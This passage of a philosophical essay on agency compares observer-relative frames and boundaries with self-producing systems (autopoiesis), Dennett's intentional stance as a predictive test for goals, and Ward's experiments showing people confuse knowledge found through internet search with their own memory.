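Parts of a similar theory exist for agents. An observer who moves a perfect memory out of an agent knows exactly what to change elsewhere so that every run keeps its probability. Jiang has shown which quantities vary with the boundary in one kind of learning problem, and how to state a guarantee that does not depend on it. The three models of the thermometer are also consistent, since the person with all the variables can explain why each of the others got a different answer. The comparison with velocity is therefore fairly good for boundaries and causal variables.

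The comparison with trains works much less well for goals and adaptivity. Nobody has a formula that converts a system's goal in one frame into its goal in another. Neither frame in the train example is better than the other, whereas almost everyone would say that a frame in which the rock wants to convince people it is a rock is a bad one. A theory of agency therefore needs a reason to prefer some frames, which the physics of steadily moving trains does not. One proposal is to derive that reason from the system itself.

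### Systems that make their own edge

In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things, unlike machines such as cars, produce themselves. They called this autopoiesis. The chemical reactions inside a cell make the molecules of its membrane. Without the membrane, the reacting chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop. The cell therefore produces its own boundary, whether or not anyone observes it.

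Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), build an account of agency on this idea, and the definition that Abel and colleagues adapt is largely theirs. They require an agent to define itself as an individual, to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment, and to regulate this activity according to some norm. They think that even very simple precursors of cells can meet all three conditions. A cell's norm comes from its situation, since the cell falls apart if it does the wrong things. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still grounds agency in systems that maintain themselves, and traces it from protocells to human autonomy.

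Abel and colleagues changed the definition's first condition when they adapted it. They ask whether a system has a boundary, and show that observers can draw many. Barandiaran and colleagues agree that observers can divide things up however they like. For example, people call a table, a lamp, a pen and a computer a "workplace" because it is convenient, though nothing in the objects marks them off from the rest of the office. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore don't count a workplace as an individual. They ask whether the system separates itself from its surroundings, and showing that observers could draw other boundaries doesn't answer that question. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that a living thing has its own identity, whereas an artefact has only the identity we give it.

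They also argue that some boundaries must be independent of observers. If an agent is an individual only because an observer says so, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs a second observer, who needs a third, and so on. This argument would be decisive if people had to be individuals in somebody's description before they could describe anything, but Abel and colleagues can reply that a woman who draws a map exists and draws it whether or not anyone has classified her, and that only the label "agent" is relative to a frame. The regress shows that some things about observers can't depend on other observers, but not that the edge of an agent is one of them.

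The cell itself is better evidence. People can be wrong about whether a membrane rebuilds itself, and its rebuilding is a reason to draw the line at the membrane rather than a micrometre further out. By the same criterion, the remembered route of the walker at the fork is inside her, because her body keeps rebuilding the tissue that holds it. The signpost and the chalk cross are outside her, and so is her companion, whose body rebuilds only itself.

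Requiring agents to produce themselves still leaves some choices open. The walker and each of her cells keep rebuilding themselves, so an observer has to say which of them she is asking about. It is also unclear why agency should require self-production, since a chess program uses information to choose moves without rebuilding itself. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call robots agents only because their parts move around together and their designers judge the results useful. Someone who wants to predict the program's next move may reply that usefulness is all she needs. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) frames the underlying question as whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or a term that people ascribe to them.

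The other two conditions bring back some of the difficulties that self-production was supposed to avoid. Barandiaran and colleagues consider counting a system as the source of an action if it supplied the energy. They reject this because the wind supplies nearly all the energy for a gliding bird, yet a bird that reaches its target with a few small wing movements has surely done something. Statistical measures of which side influences the other don't resolve this either, they say, because the measures rely on assumptions about the data that may not hold.

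### The submarine pilot

Maturana and Varela held that observers make a difference. In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), they imagine a man who has spent his whole life in a submarine and knows how to operate it. From the shore, we watch the submarine avoid reefs and surface gracefully, and we congratulate him over the radio. He is baffled, because he knows nothing about reefs or surfacing. He has only moved levers and turned knobs to maintain certain relations between his dial readings.

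For Maturana and Varela, the pilot's position is like that of a nervous system. A nervous system's activity depends on its own state and on the disturbances that reach it, and "avoiding a reef" occurs only in the description of someone who can see both the submarine and the sea. Identifying a changed reading as an input from the world also requires such an observer, because the pilot has only the readings, while the person on the shore can see that a reef caused the change.

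The example shows that a system can have a boundary that nobody drew, even though much of what we say about its behaviour requires an outside view. The submarine's hull keeps the water out whoever is looking. The pilot's account is complete if he wants to know which lever moves which needle. But an engineer who wants to know why this submarine is still afloat when another one sank has to mention the reefs, just as von Uexküll needed a real mammal to explain why a tick had missed. The reefs were there before anyone stood on the shore, but the onlooker connects them to the dials and can be wrong about that connection, for example if the sonar is broken and the pilot was lucky.

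The dials also make it hard for the pilot to find where he ends and his environment begins. A fault in a gauge and a change in the water might move the same needle in the same way. He could learn to tell them apart by turning a knob and seeing which readings change, but he can't go outside to check.

### When it helps to assume a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to choose between frames regardless of how a system is made. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer or evolution intended. In the intentional stance, we assume that it has beliefs and desires and will do whatever makes sense given them. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by taking the intentional stance.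 Abel and colleagues suggest that theorists could turn his idea into a formal rule for selecting frames by their power to predict or explain.

Dennett uses a lectern to show why not everything passes the test. We could say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This fits its behaviour perfectly but doesn't help us predict it, because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move.

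The mouse passes this test. Suppose an experimenter switches at random between the two arrangements of the cheese and between normal and very slippery ice, and lets the mouse learn each time. An observer who knows only that the mouse chooses right half the time has one bit of uncertainty before each choice. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, and knows where the cheese is and how slippery the ice is, can predict every choice. A third observer could do as well by listing what the mouse chooses in each of the four cases. But suppose the mouse now learns that it will go where it intends 60% of the time and that the cheese is on the right 20% of the time. The list doesn't cover this case. The observer who assumes a goal can still predict that the mouse will choose left, because choosing left would reach the cheese 56% of the time and choosing right only 44%.

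Once someone has specified which behaviour to predict and from what information, there is a fact about how much an assumption improves prediction. The improvement also comes in degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* follows Dennett in replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is goal-directed with a continuous measure based on prediction error, so a thermostat can be a little goal-directed and a mouse more so.

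The improvement depends on what the observer already knows. A being who could calculate the path of every particle in the mouse would predict it perfectly without mentioning cheese. Dennett answers that this being would still miss a real pattern, because it couldn't see that countless different arrangements of particles all end with the mouse eating. This seems right, and it makes his position stronger than the claim that agents are whatever we find it useful to call agents, because the pattern exists even if an observer knows enough not to need it.

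Predictive usefulness is a better guide to whether a system has goals than to where it ends. We can describe Otto as a man who reads a notebook, or describe the man and notebook together as a system that remembers an address. Both descriptions predict that he will walk to 53rd Street. Moving a perfect memory across the boundary doesn't change any prediction either, so no predictive test could show which side the memory belongs on. An observer could then choose the simpler or more convenient description, but people may disagree about which is simpler, and in these cases it is fair to call the choice arbitrary.

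### Mistaking the internet for oneself

The observer may also be the agent. The walker doesn't usually work out where she ends, but some of her judgments depend on it, such as whether she could find the hut without her phone. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) tested how well people make such judgments in eight experiments with 1,917 participants.

Some participants answered general knowledge questions using Google, and others answered without help. According to the New Statesman, those who could use Google were more likely to say afterwards that they were smart and that their memory was better than most people's. They also tended to overestimate how well they would score on a quiz without Google.

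People who have just got a lot of questions right may feel clever even if they know where the answers came from, so these results alone don't show that they confused two sources. The forecasts are stronger evidence, because someone who kept track of the source would have allowed for losing access to it. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes an experiment that tested this confusion directly. People answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia. They then saw those questions again, mixed with 20 new ones, and had to say whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. Google users were less accurate than Wikipedia users, and more likely to credit their own memory with something they had found online.

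Both websites are outside the person's head, so location can't explain the difference. Ward attributes the confusion to how quickly and smoothly a search engine delivers an answer, which leaves people little to remember about having looked. On Wikipedia, people may have to open an article and search for the right line, and that effort could help them remember where the answer was. The comparison doesn't isolate speed, because the two websites also differ in other ways, such as how much people read before finding the answer.

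A defender of extended cognition might welcome the finding. Clark and Chalmers wanted outside information to be easy to access and automatically endorsed, and people who can't tell Google from their own memory seem to use it that way. But feeling that something is part of you doesn't make it part of you. The experiment itself assumes that each piece of information has an actual source, whatever the participant believes, because otherwise nobody could have scored badly.

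The defender could still say that, while the connection lasts, a person together with Google has a better memory than most people. The boast may be true of that combined system. But a forecast about a quiz without Google can only be about the person alone, and by that boundary the participants were wrong about themselves.
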